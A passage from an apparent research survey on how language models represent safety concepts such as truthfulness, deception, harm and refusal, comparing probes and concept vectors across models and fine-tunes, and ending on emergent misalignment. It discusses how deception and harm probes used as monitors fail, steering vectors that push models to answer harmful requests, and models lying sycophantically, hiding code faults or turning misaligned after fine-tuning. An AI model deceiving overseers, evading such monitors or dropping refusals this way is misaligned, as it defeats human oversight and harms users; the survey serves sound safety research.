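It is less clear whether that representation extends to lies, partly because the unusual lies are debatable examples. To create "sycophantic lies", Ying and colleagues asked a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie. But a model that defers to a supposed mathematician may now represent the new answer as more likely to be correct, in which case it is mistaken rather than lying. For the other kind, they told the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies, because the user expected false ones. A probe trained on those labels scored 0.28 on ordinary truth, well below chance, so it had partly learned literal truth with the labels reversed.

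Fine-tuning also affects how these properties relate. In the base versions of two Llama models, probes for ordinary truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Two models could therefore match on factual truth but differ on sycophancy because their developers fine-tuned them differently.

Probes built to detect deception have similar problems. Researchers often build them from a pair of instructions, one calling for honesty and one for deceit. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that the choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance. The best universal probe improved the area under the curve by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108. Choosing probes after seeing the results inflates the second figure, though tests on synthetic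 data suggested that similar gains are possible when the type of deception is known in advance. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes a benchmark that sorts lies by the model's reason for lying and by the belief involved. Detectors often fail to transfer between these types of lie, particularly when the transcript alone doesn't reveal the lie.

### Recognising harm and declining a request

Models sometimes accept harmful requests and refuse harmless ones, which lets researchers separate recognising harm from refusing. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared activations at two points in the prompt. Harmful requests clustered together at the last token of the user's instruction, whether or not the model refused them. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting that ends the user's turn, requests clustered by whether the model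 refused them.

The second pattern could still reflect harm if the model had misjudged the requests it accepted. To test this, Zhao and colleagues appended a question asking whether the request could cause harm, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness vector to a harmless request changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal vector generally left it at "No". Either vector could normally make the model refuse the same sort of request, so the different answers are good evidence that the two vectors have different causal roles.

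*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) supports the distinction between recognizing harm and refusing in a multilingual model. The cosine similarity between the model's harm direction and the activation change that accompanies refusal did not exceed 0.10 at any layer. A researcher who compares "harm" at the end of the instruction in one model with "harm" at the end of the prompt in another may therefore be comparing recognition with refusal.

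Refusal also has several forms. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, examined eleven kinds of refusal and non-compliance, including refusals of hate speech, of requests with missing information, and of questions that treat the model as a person. For each kind, they built a concept vector from about 32 prompts that call for non-compliance and as many benign ones. Some of the resulting directions were close and others nearly perpendicular:

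| Reasons for declining | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Hate speech and help with crimes | 0.92 |
| Help with crimes and unqualified professional advice | 0.80 |
| Hate speech and treating the model as a person | 0.42 |
| General safety and missing information | 0.13 |
| Missing information and harmless requests that sound dangerous | −0.06 |

Adding any of these directions made the models refuse more, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. Overlap among SAE features may explain why. Joad and colleagues listed the 1,000 features most associated with each kind. In a middle layer of Gemma, the eleven lists contained only about 1,400 different features, and 517 of them appeared on every list. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions combine a shared core with more specialised features. The overlap might be weaker evidence for this, however, if few features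 ever fire at the token they examined.

Some of the geometry may come from the datasets. The direction for safety refusals in CoCoNot, one of the four datasets, had a similarity of 0.81 to 0.89 with the four SorryBench directions, but only 0.66 with the WildGuardMix safety direction. CoCoNot and SorryBench had no matching benign prompts, so the researchers took some from WildGuardMix. Directions from these two datasets may therefore reflect differences in writing style between datasets as well as the reason for refusing.

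Evidence conflicts on whether harm is one concept. Zhao and colleagues report that harmfulness directions vary more between categories of risk than refusal directions do. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, however, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained probes for 55 categories, from employment scams to racial hate, and found that a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the probe directions' combined squared length in almost every layer. They trained each probe on only ten harmful prompts from its category and ten ordinary prompts from another dataset, so all 55 could have learned the difference between the two datasets. This is more plausible because the probes' accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on prompts from elsewhere.

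Low-level cues can make a harm probe look much better than it is. Maruyama and Pace, in *harmfulness directions in olmo*, an exploratory report on seven categories of harm, found AUROC scores of about 0.9 even at the start of pretraining, when the model had learned almost nothing. Rewriting the test prompts with different vocabulary lowered the early scores to between 0.6 and 0.8. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, noticed that the harmful prompts in one popular dataset all end with a full stop, while most of the benign prompts usually paired with them don't. He removed the punctuation because it alone would separate the two sets almost perfectly. Otherwise, a harm probe could detect only full stops and still agree closely between training runs.

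### Whose intent a probe detects

A conversation can involve the intentions of the user, of a character in a story and of the model itself. These can differ, as in the following invented examples:

| Situation | Who intends to deceive |
|---|---|
| A fraudster asks which staff at a bank approve payments, and the model answers accurately | The user |
| A novelist asks for a scene in which a con man lies to a widow | The character |
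| A user asks for a code review, and the model hides a fault that it has found | The model |

The evidence is most direct for the user's intent. Llorente-Saguer found that a single direction separated harmful from benign requests in twelve small models, with an average AUROC of 0.982. The test included harmless requests that superficially resemble harmful ones, so the direction must reflect more than alarming words. But the harmful requests state their purpose openly, so the direction could reflect dangerous content instead of the user's intent. A better test would keep the request the same and vary the reason given earlier in the conversation. For example, a toxicologist and a jealous husband might ask the same question about poison.

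Role-play makes a character's intent hard to separate from the model's. One deception probe tested in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) was trained on scenarios in which a character has an incentive either to tell the truth or to deceive someone. Using such a probe to monitor the model assumes that the model represents a character's deception and its own in the same way. The paper tests eight probes on a persona that contradicts facts, and it reports failures in role-play. It also notes that some of the deception probes effectively learned to detect lies. Lying and deception differ in role-play, where a character's false line is a lie within the story but deceives nobody if the user asked for it.

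Evidence is thinnest for the model's own intent. Natarajan and colleagues argue that their instruction pairs capture deceptive intent more than particular content, which would explain why the wording of the instructions matters so much. But a model that deceives because the prompt told it to may only be following instructions or playing a part. The insider-trading and deliberate-underperformance tests that Ying and colleagues used are more realistic, but they also encourage the model to lie for a specified goal. Unprompted intent is harder to study because researchers need a way to label it without relying on the probe they want to test.

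### Whether a second sample gives the same vector

Even a well-defined concept can yield different vectors if each comes from too few examples. Said, Oguntade and colleagues (2026) measured this for sentiment in *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility*. In each language, they used 100 pairs of messages about 25 topics, with one pleased and one annoyed message per pair. They chose a layer using ten topics, then repeatedly split the other fifteen into two groups, built a concept vector from each group, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two vectors, called split-half agreement. They kept each topic in one group so that shared subject matter would not inflate the result.

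| Language | Split-half agreement across four models |
|---|---|
| English | 0.737–0.870 |
| Hausa | 0.589–0.762 |
| Yoruba | 0.101–0.399 |

Probes still predicted sentiment better than chance in every language and model. In one Gemma model, the two Yoruba vectors were almost perpendicular, with an agreement of 0.101, but a probe at the same layer was 62.5% accurate. The languages also differ in how much training text the models saw and how many tokens each word needs. Said and colleagues don't claim to separate these causes, so the low agreement doesn't show that sentiment is inherently harder to represent in Yoruba.

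A simple model shows how two vectors can disagree but both classify well. Let *d* be the true difference between the average activations for pleased and annoyed messages. Let σ² be the variance of the differences between individual pairs, summed over all dimensions. An estimate from *n* pairs equals *d* plus an error with an average squared length of σ²/*n*. In high dimensions, errors from separate samples are nearly perpendicular to each other and to *d*, so the cosine similarity between two estimates is about

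|*d*|² ÷ (|*d*|² + σ²/*n*)

Suppose |*d*|² is 1, σ² is 90 and *n* is 30. The error has a squared length of 3, and the similarity is 1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 0.25. If messages vary independently and evenly over 4,096 dimensions, very little of the variation falls along any one direction, so either vector still classifies about 99% of new messages correctly. If the same variation is confined to 100 dimensions, accuracy drops to about 65%, close to the Yoruba result. With 270 pairs instead of 30, the similarity rises to 0.75.

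Each half also contains fewer examples than the full set, so split-half agreement understates the reliability of a vector built from all the examples. The Spearman–Brown formula estimates the full reliability as 2*r* ÷ (1 + *r*), where *r* is the agreement between halves. An agreement of 0.870 becomes 0.93, and 0.101 becomes 0.18. Researchers can use these values in the noise correction for comparisons between runs, though Said and colleagues warn that its assumptions may not hold for activations.

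A vector can be highly reliable without representing the intended concept. One layer of AfroLlama, a model for African languages, gave Yoruba sentiment vectors with an agreement of 0.943, but their direction was almost identical to one for sentence length, with a cosine similarity of 0.997. Said and colleagues excluded such layers. Without that check, they would have mistaken a very stable low-level feature for sentiment.

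Sampling noise can't explain the differences between kinds of refusal. When Joad and colleagues drew new samples of prompts, directions for the same kind of refusal had an average similarity of at least 0.97 in every individual category. This overstates reliability for the smallest categories, since any two samples of 32 from 50 hate-speech prompts must share at least 14. But the average was 0.99 for questions that treat the model as a person, a category with 1,500 prompts. Correcting for noise would barely change the similarity of 0.13 between general safety refusals and refusals for missing information.

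### What to check before comparing two models

The first step is to choose which property to compare and find examples in which it varies independently of similar properties. For deception, these would include honest mistakes, misleading truths and lies told by fictional characters. For harm, they would include requests that the model recognises as harmful but accepts. Running the same probe on an untrained network, and on texts reworded to remove telltale words, would show how much the probe depends on surface cues.

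The measurement procedure also needs to be the same in both models. Llorente-Saguer built one harm direction from the largest value of each activation dimension across the prompt's tokens, and another from the final token alone. In the same layer, the two directions were about 73 degrees apart, a cosine similarity of about 0.29, although each worked well on the other's activations. He concludes that probes find directions specific to the extraction method. Since Zhao and colleagues found that the final token mainly represents refusal, the two methods may also have measured partly different concepts. Either way, a similarity of 0.29 between two training runs would be little evidence that the runs represent harm differently if researchers had extracted the activations differently in each.

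Researchers should measure reliability across datasets as well as within them. The WildGuardMix safety direction had an agreement of 0.98 with resampled versions of itself, but only 0.66 with the CoCoNot safety direction. So if one run's vector comes from WildGuardMix and the other's from CoCoNot, the best agreement to expect is about 0.66, even if the two runs are identical.

For probes, cosine similarity can also be the wrong measure. Ying and colleagues instead used a version that gives more weight to directions along which activations vary more. For probes *a* and *b*, it is

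*a*ᵀΣ*b* ÷ √(*a*ᵀΣ*a* × *b*ᵀΣ*b*)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is the same as the correlation between the two probes' scores. Suppose activations have two uncorrelated numbers with variances of 100 and 1, and the probes are (1, 2) and (1, −2). Their ordinary cosine similarity is (1 − 4) ÷ 5 = −0.6, but their scores correlate at (100 − 4) ÷ (100 + 4) = 0.92. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Some of the low similarities between truth probes may therefore exaggerate how differently they behave, though the failures of transfer that Azizian and colleagues observed are real.

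Average performance can hide failures too. When Llorente-Saguer applied a harm direction from the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version, AUROC fell only from 0.979 to 0.922. But at a threshold that flagged 1% of benign requests, the share of harmful requests detected fell from 75.1% to 17.5%. The second result would matter much more to an auditor who monitors millions of mostly harmless requests.

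If the claim is about causal roles, researchers also need to check that steering changes only the intended concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with sentences labelled for sentiment, subject area, tense and grammatical voice. Most SAE features responded to only one of these properties, but steering a feature often changed several. A vector that responds only to honesty might likewise change politeness or confidence when added to a model's activations, and researchers could mistake a difference in those side effects for a difference in honesty.

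Testing whether abstract concepts vary more across training runs than low-level features requires running the same checks on both, with a similar number of examples, variety of datasets and care in labeling.

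## Safety concepts compared across model families

Model families differ in much more than seed, so a concept that matches between Llama and Qwen should match at least as well between two training runs of the same design. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because either the seed or one of the other differences could have caused it.

### A thousand concepts from matched stories

Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, compared 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts that bear on AI safety, such as truthfulness versus lying, admitting versus hiding an error, and pursuing a goal sincerely versus merely exploiting the reward for it. Two language models wrote stories for each pair in five languages and ten genres, from diary entries to news reports. For each situation it invented, the writing model wrote two stories with the same characters, one expressing the concept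 and the other its opposite. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of each pair, more than two million in total, for about $500.

The researchers ran the stories through Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. They built a concept vector for each pair from activations averaged over every token after the first 50 in a story. The two versions of a story share a situation, so most of its influence on the vector cancels out. For every pair and every model, the researchers also used the vectors to find passages in real chats or web pages that a separate language model judged to express the concept. Steering with the vectors moved the models' answers towards the intended concept.

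Scherbakov and colleagues compared the models using representational similarity analysis (RSA). Within each model, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of concept vectors, giving each concept a profile of its similarities to the other 1,035. They then calculated the rank correlation between each concept's profiles in different models. The median correlation, averaged over the three pairs of models, was 0.987, and 90% of concepts scored above 0.967. Agreement was lowest for concepts about procedure, such as finding an exact solution rather than a numerical estimate (0.868) or working backward from a goal (0.896). It was highest, above 0.994, for dispositions such as setting boundaries and active listening.

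The main dimensions of variation among the concept vectors also matched across the three models. The largest runs roughly from good to bad, with earning trust near one end and exploitation near the other. The next five concern order, authenticity, self-expansion (such as seeking influence or status), admitting uncertainty, and tradition. The concepts' positions on each of the six dimensions correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 between Qwen and the other two models. Scherbakov and colleagues conclude that any one of these models can be used in place of the others to study broad questions about how concepts group together.

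### How many stories a vector needs

The same experiment shows how easily a small sample could hide this agreement. The researchers built pairs of vectors for the same concept, in the same model, from separate samples of stories:

| Stories per side | AUROC on new stories | Cosine similarity between the two vectors |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.81–0.93 | 0.39–0.47 |
| 128 | 0.985–0.997 | 0.91–0.93 |

The ranges cover the medians for the three models. Eight stories are enough to classify well but not to fix a direction.

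Sampling noise accounts for these figures almost exactly. The formula that estimated agreement between sentiment vectors, |*d*|² ÷ (|*d*|² + σ²/*n*), applies here too. Similarities of 0.39 to 0.47 at *n* = 8 imply that the noise variance σ² is 9 to 12.5 times |*d*|², the squared length of the true difference. The formula then predicts 0.91 to 0.93 at *n* = 128, which is what the researchers found. At *n* = 500 it predicts about 0.98, but the actual figure was 0.994 to 0.995, probably because the samples of 500 kept each story together with its counterpart, so more of the shared situation cancelled out.

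Some safety concepts need particularly large samples of stories to produce a stable vector. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, egoism versus altruism, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that only resembles the intended one) were among the slowest 5% of pairs to stabilise in all three models. The best simple predictor was vocabulary. The more similar the words on the two sides of a pair, the more stories its vector needed. Honest and dishonest characters use much the same words, so in a small study that didn't correct for noise, unreliable honesty vectors could easily look like a difference between models.

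### Other explanations for the agreement

All three models' vectors come from the same stories, so any quirks in the stories would affect them similarly. The choice of writing model does affect the vectors. Within a single model, vectors from the two writing models' stories had a median cosine similarity of only about 0.87, and noise at that sample size would explain very little of the shortfall from 1. A stricter comparison would build Qwen's vectors from one writing model's stories and Llama's from the other's.

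Vocabulary could also produce agreement. Scherbakov and colleagues gave a classifier only the counts of words and two-word phrases in each English story, and it separated the two sides of each concept with a median AUROC of 0.986. For example, "sorry" appears in 39 of 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. Any model that represents word use would place concepts with similar vocabularies close together, whether or not it represented the concepts themselves.

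To test this, the researchers took ten pairs and replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" and "place". In Qwen, eight of the ten new vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals, and the lowest was 0.78. This is good evidence that the vectors don't depend on a few marker words. But the edited stories still differ in many less distinctive words, and the test covered only one model, so it doesn't show how closely different models would still agree after the same edits. A useful control would build the table of similarities from word counts alone and compare it with the models' tables. If the word-count table matched the models' tables nearly as well as those tables match one another, the models might share little beyond vocabulary. Truthfulness versus lying is a good pair to examine closely, because word counts separate it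 less well (0.834).

A third concern is that a few broad dimensions dominate the comparison. A dimension that holds a share *p* of the vectors' total squared length contributes to the squared similarities in the table in proportion to *p*², so large dimensions have more weight in the table than in the vectors. In Qwen, the top six dimensions hold 64% of the squared length, no other dimension holds more than 2.5%, and the sum of *p*² over all dimensions is about 0.097. The smaller dimensions can therefore contribute at most 0.36 × 0.025 = 0.009, or about 9% of the total. At least 90% of what RSA compares here is the position of concepts on six broad scales, such as good versus bad.

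The finer detail probably matches too, but this is less certain. A correlation of 0.987 leaves roughly 1.3% of the variation unshared. If all of that 1.3% is in the finer detail, at least a seventh of the finer detail is unshared. Two models could therefore both represent deception and betrayal as bad and inauthentic but differ somewhat in how they distinguish the two, which would matter to an auditor. Removing the six dimensions and repeating the comparison would directly measure how well the finer detail matches.

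Procedural concepts may score low simply because model families use different chat formats. These concepts concern how an answer is presented, and the vectors for two of them, finding an exact solution and working backward, are among those that change most when the same story appears in a different prompt format. The vectors for dispositions such as comforting versus tormenting hardly change with format.

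The models are much less alike in which words a concept promotes. When the researchers multiplied each vector by the model's output weights and listed the 20 words it promoted most, two models' lists for the same concept shared about one word on average. This overlap is above chance, but its small size is weak evidence that the concept's causal role differs between models, because the calculation skips all the layers between the vector and the output.

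The 1,036 pairs include no low-level features for comparison, which is the most important gap in the evidence for the hypothesis. The correlation of 0.987 doesn't show whether safety concepts vary more than low-level features, because the figure for spelling and punctuation might be 0.999 or only 0.95. The easiest way to find out would be to add a few hundred pairs of stories that differ only in a low-level property, such as whether they contain semicolons or words beginning with "Tor", and run them through the same procedure. For now, the result supports the narrower conclusion that abstract safety concepts can be organised very similarly even in models with different designs and training data.

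### Ten behaviours and 300 anchor prompts

Kim and Han (2026), in *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, compared fewer concepts in more families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Phi and Gemma. Their ten behavioural axes included refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and mathematics. For each axis and model, they built a concept vector from 100 pairs of prompts, using the activation at the last token of each prompt. The refusal axis contrasts harmful requests with harmless ones, so it may reflect both recognition of harm and refusal.

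To compare the vectors, Kim and Han extended the relative representations of Moschella and colleagues from individual inputs to directions, with 300 other prompts as the anchors. If *a*ᵢ is a model's activation for anchor *i* and *μ* is the average over all the anchors, a concept vector *v* becomes

*u*(*v*) = (cos(*v*, *a*₁ − *μ*), cos(*v*, *a*₂ − *μ*), …, cos(*v*, *a*₃₀₀ − *μ*))

The agreement between two models is the cosine similarity between their lists. Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi it averaged 0.79. Between Gemma and the other four it averaged only 0.19. Averaging the published figures for each axis gives:

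| Axis | Among Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Between Gemma and the others |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Emotion | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Factual questions | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Scientific reasoning | 0.57 | −0.08 |

Refusal and toxicity, which matter most for safety, are near the top in the first four families. Again, there is no low-level axis for comparison. The differences between axes may also partly reflect noise, because each vector comes from only 100 pairs.

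For four axes, the two sides come from different datasets. For example, the toxicity axis contrasts offensive online comments with news stories, which differ in much more than toxicity. These differences don't seem to explain the overall agreement, because those four axes average 0.81 and the six that use a single dataset average 0.78. A bigger problem is the lack of a baseline. Kim and Han show on a map that vectors for the same axis cluster together, but they don't report how similar the lists are for different axes. If refusal in Llama and sentiment in Qwen scored 0.5, the overall average of 0.79 would be less impressive.

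Tests on a model that contributed no labelled examples provide better evidence. To test detection, Kim and Han trained probes on the anchor descriptions of prompts from four models and applied them to a fifth. When the fifth was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the probes identified which of the ten axes a prompt belonged to in 83% of cases, compared with 10% by chance. They also distinguished the two sides of an axis with an average AUROC of 0.95. When the fifth was Gemma, accuracy in identifying the axis was 16% and the average AUROC was 0.74.

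For steering, they averaged the lists from the source models into a single list *c*, then built a vector for the new model by adding up its own anchor activations, each centred, scaled to length 1 and weighted by the matching entry of *c*. The table gives the change in Mistral's behaviour between steering strongly against refusal and steering strongly towards it:

| Test prompts | Transferred vector | Mistral's own vector | Random vector |
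|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
| JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |

The transferred vector therefore kept between 71% and 98% of the effect. The score is the share of answers that a safety classifier labeled safe, so it also counts harmless answers that aren't refusals. For sentiment and emotion, the transferred vectors had a little under half the effect of Mistral's own vectors. Neither the transferred vectors nor Mistral's own controlled bias reliably.

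### Why Gemma agrees in one study but not in the other

Both studies used the same instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B. In one, its concepts are arranged almost exactly as in Qwen and Llama, but in the other it is the exception. The studies differ mainly in the measure, token position and layer they used.

The measure seems the most likely cause. RSA compares concept vectors with one another, whereas anchor projection compares them with the activations of whole prompts. If a model's activations vary enormously along one direction that has little to do with the concepts, that direction will dominate its anchors. In an invented example, model A has activations of two numbers and four anchors: (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). Its concept vector is (1, 0), so its list of similarities to the anchors is (1, 0, −1, 0). Model B is the same except for a third number, which is 10, −10, 10 and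 −10 for the four anchors. If B's concept vector is (1, 0, 0.2), its list is proportional to (3, −2, 1, −2), and the cosine similarity between the two lists is only 0.33. But RSA would show almost no difference, because B's concept vector has barely moved: its cosine similarity with another concept, (0, 1, 0.2), is 0.04, compared with 0 for the corresponding pair in A.

Delisle and Tan found dominant directions like this in many language models. Nobody seems to have tested whether one is responsible here, but Kim and Han's results suggest that the low agreement exaggerates how unusual Gemma is. On factual questions, Gemma's vector pointed slightly away from the others' (−0.12), yet the probe from the other models separated Gemma's factual prompts from opinion questions with an AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC was 0.93 for toxicity and 0.97 for mathematics. Probes from Gemma alone transferred to Mistral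 with an average AUROC of 0.92, close to the 0.94 to 0.95 for probes from Llama, Qwen or Phi alone. The ten-way classifier also failed systematically. It correctly classified 87% of Gemma's refusal prompts and 56% of its science prompts but almost none of its other prompts, as if something had shifted all of Gemma's prompts towards the same part of the space.

Token position could also matter. Scherbakov and colleagues averaged activations over hundreds of tokens in a story, while Kim and Han used only the final token. That token is part of the formatting that introduces the model's reply, and this formatting differs between families. Zhao and colleagues found that activations there mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse. Gemma might prepare its replies differently from other families even if it represents the content of a prompt similarly.

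The choice of layer explains part of the failure in detection. Kim and Han picked one layer per model to maximise agreement across families, which put Llama's about three-eighths of the way through the network and Gemma's about five-eighths. When they repeated the test with every model at five-eighths, which left Gemma's layer unchanged, average accuracy over the five families rose from 0.70 to 0.74 and the standard deviation fell from 0.27 to 0.18. If the other four models stayed near 0.83, Gemma's accuracy must have risen from 0.16 to about 0.4 just from changing the other models' layers. It would still be far below their scores.

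Comparing the cosine similarities among Kim and Han's ten concept vectors, 45 per model, could separate these explanations. If Gemma's 45 match those of the other families, the anchors are the source of the disagreement. If they don't, the token position or the example prompts are the more likely cause. For now, the anchor result is weak evidence that Gemma represents safety concepts differently, and an auditor who relied on it alone could wrongly conclude that a deception probe has no counterpart in Gemma.

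### Carrying concept vectors across with a linear map

Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, fitted a linear map between each pair of models from Llama2-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama3.1-8B. The map *T* minimises ‖*B* − *AT*‖², where the rows of *A* and *B* are the source and target models' activations on the same texts. They multiplied a concept vector from the source model by *T* and used the result to steer the target model. They tested eleven concepts, including harmfulness, sycophancy, refusal and corrigibility, which here means accepting correction from people.

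The transfers seem to work in most cases. Llama2 gave harmful answers to none of the test requests without steering, and to 96% when steered with either its own harmfulness vector or the one mapped from Qwen2. Random maps failed, and so did source vectors used without a map. Huang and colleagues count 4 failures in 216 cases, but their published results appear to contain 108 comparisons between a transferred vector and no steering, in which the score moved in the intended direction in 96, stayed the same in 2 and moved the wrong way in 10. In those 10 cases, the target model's own vector also moved the score the wrong way, so the map doesn't seem to be the cause.

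However, the researchers fitted each map to the same texts that defined the concept, which makes success almost automatic. If there are fewer texts than numbers in an activation, *T* can usually map the source's activations on those texts exactly onto the target's, so that *AT* = *B*. *T* then also maps the source's average activation for positive examples to the target's, and likewise for negative examples. It therefore maps the difference between the source's averages, which is the source's concept vector, to the target's concept vector. This would happen even if the two models represented the concept in unrelated ways.

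The more informative test used a map fitted to texts about a different concept. In that case, 22 of the 108 comparisons moved the wrong way. Harmfulness suffered most. Averaged over the six ordered pairs of models, the share of harmful answers was 94% with a map fitted to texts about harmfulness and 51% with a map fitted to texts about something else:

| Source → target | Map fitted to harmfulness | Map fitted to another concept |
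|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 → Llama2 | 96% | 94% |
| Llama3.1 → Llama2 | 96% | 36% |
| Llama2 → Qwen2 | 90% | 42% |
| Llama3.1 → Qwen2 | 88% | 32% |
| Llama2 → Llama3.1 | 96% | 38% |
| Qwen2 → Llama3.1 | 98% | 64% |

The 32% rate is far above the 0% to 4% without steering, so a map fitted without the harmfulness texts still transferred some of the concept. This supports a shared linear structure, though a less complete one than the first test suggests. The drop may have occurred because the fitting texts varied too little in harmfulness, so it doesn't prove that the rest of the concept is specific to each model. Adding unlabelled text about harm might recover much of the loss, as relevant text did for Armstrong and colleagues.

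Steering vectors can also transfer from small models to larger ones. Steering Qwen2-0.5B with its harmfulness vector made at most 54% of its answers harmful, but the same vector, mapped to Qwen2-7B, made at least 86% of the larger model's answers harmful. The small model seems to represent the concept well enough to produce a good vector, even though it can't write convincing harmful answers.

### Whether models agree with people

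Models could share a concept of honesty or harm that differs from the human one. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) compared 21 language models with people, using behaviour rather than activations. Following earlier experiments with human participants, they gave each model a word, such as "justice", and asked for the properties or situations that came to mind. They sorted the answers into categories such as sensory experience, emotion, social context and word association. For each category, they calculated its share of the answers to each word and correlated these shares between models and people.

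| Words | Best model's correlation with people | Agreement between groups of people |
|---|---|---|
| 293 abstract nouns | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| 235 abstract words | 0.37 | 0.92 |
| 119 concrete words | 0.53 | 0.92 |

Models gave more word associations than people did, and fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models did no better. Chlapanis and colleagues describe the gap as specific to abstract concepts, but this overstates the result, since even the best model fell well short of human agreement on concrete words. Much of the gap depends on the task. When the researchers asked models to rate directly how strongly words relate to dimensions such as colour, emotion or morality, the best model's correlation with people was 0.76, compared with about 0.87 between groups of people.

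Chlapanis and colleagues also compared Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with one another. On abstract words, the three models agreed much more with each other than with people, while on concrete words the two levels of agreement were similar. This doesn't establish that the models agree with one another better on abstract words than on concrete ones, because their correlations with people fell from between 0.47 and 0.53 on concrete words to between 0.18 and 0.30 on abstract ones. Agreement between models could have stayed the same, or even fallen a little, and still have far exceeded agreement with people. Chlapanis and colleagues suggest that similar training data and post-training may explain part of what the models have in common. Two training runs on the same data would have even more in common.

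Models' internal representations of moral concepts are similarly far from human judgement, and agree less with each other. In *Representational alignment yields generalizable safety in language models*, Li, Teng and colleagues (2026) studied 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. They selected the most typical examples of ten categories from crowdsourced moral judgements. The categories form five opposed pairs. For each model, they subtracted the overall mean from the activations, averaged the results over each category's examples, and calculated the cosine similarity between the two averages in each pair. A negative value means that the model represents the two categories in opposite directions.

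| Opposed categories | Average similarity (± standard deviation across models) | Models with a positive value |
|---|---|---|
| Sanctity and degradation | −0.75 ± 0.15 | 0 of 23 |
| Loyalty and betrayal | −0.56 ± 0.28 | 2 of 23 |
| Fairness and cheating | −0.29 ± 0.43 | 4 of 23 |
| Care and harm | 0.31 ± 0.38 | 18 of 23 |
| Authority and subversion | 0.65 ± 0.26 | 21 of 23 |

Models vary widely on care and harm but are fairly consistent on sanctity and degradation. Both pairs are abstract, so abstraction alone can't explain the difference. Base and fine-tuned versions of the same model mostly showed similar patterns across layers, which suggests much of the variation comes from pretraining or the models' designs.

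The variation on harm seems to contradict the near-perfect agreement that Scherbakov and colleagues found, but the two results can both be right. Examples of care and harm often share a subject, such as how people treat friends and family. Suppose a model's averages for the two categories are *t* + *c* and *t* − *c*, where *t* represents the shared subject, *c* represents the moral contrast, and the two are perpendicular. The similarity between the averages is then

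(|*t*|² − |*c*|²) ÷ (|*t*|² + |*c*|²)

This equals 0.31 when |*t*|² is 1.9 times |*c*|². It changes with how strongly a model represents the subject, even if every model represents the contrast identically. Subtracting one average from the other removes *t* and leaves 2*c*, and matched stories further reduce the subject's influence. Li and colleagues' measure therefore probably exaggerates how much models differ in how they represent harm itself.

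The models capture degrees of harm poorly, and the shared subject can't explain this as easily. People consider a killing a more typical case of harm than a slap. Li and colleagues tested whether actions that people rated as more typical of a category were closer to the category's average in each model. Even at the best layer, the rank correlation averaged only 0.37 across models and categories and never exceeded 0.55. Some of the shortfall may be noise, because each typicality rating came from a single person. But if most of it is real, a harm probe could transfer successfully from one model to another and still rank harmful actions quite differently than people would.

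## Whether separate fine-tunes share a direction for misalignment

Fine-tuning one model several times changes much less than switching to another model family. Emergent misalignment, a side effect of fine-tuning, lets researchers compare an abstract concept across those runs. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws that the answers never mentioned. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that a model trained this way starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. Betley's team counted 20% of answers as misaligned on eight questions it had selected, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Most of the effect disappeared when the team presented the same code as material for a security course.

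Other datasets have the same effect, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. These datasets have little in common on the surface. If each one changes a model's activations in the same direction, that direction probably represents something abstract, such as a willingness to do harm.

### The evidence for one direction

Anna Soligo and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that separate fine-tunes share a similar direction for misalignment. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on different datasets, computed a misalignment direction for each resulting model from differences in average activations, and compared the directions. According to Nadaf, the cosine similarity between any two was above 0.8 in all but four layers. Two random directions in this model would typically have a cosine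 similarity of about 0.014 in absolute value.

Soligo's team also removed a direction from the activations while a model wrote. If *v* is the direction, scaled to length 1, removal replaces each activation *h* with

*h* − (*h*·*v*)*v*

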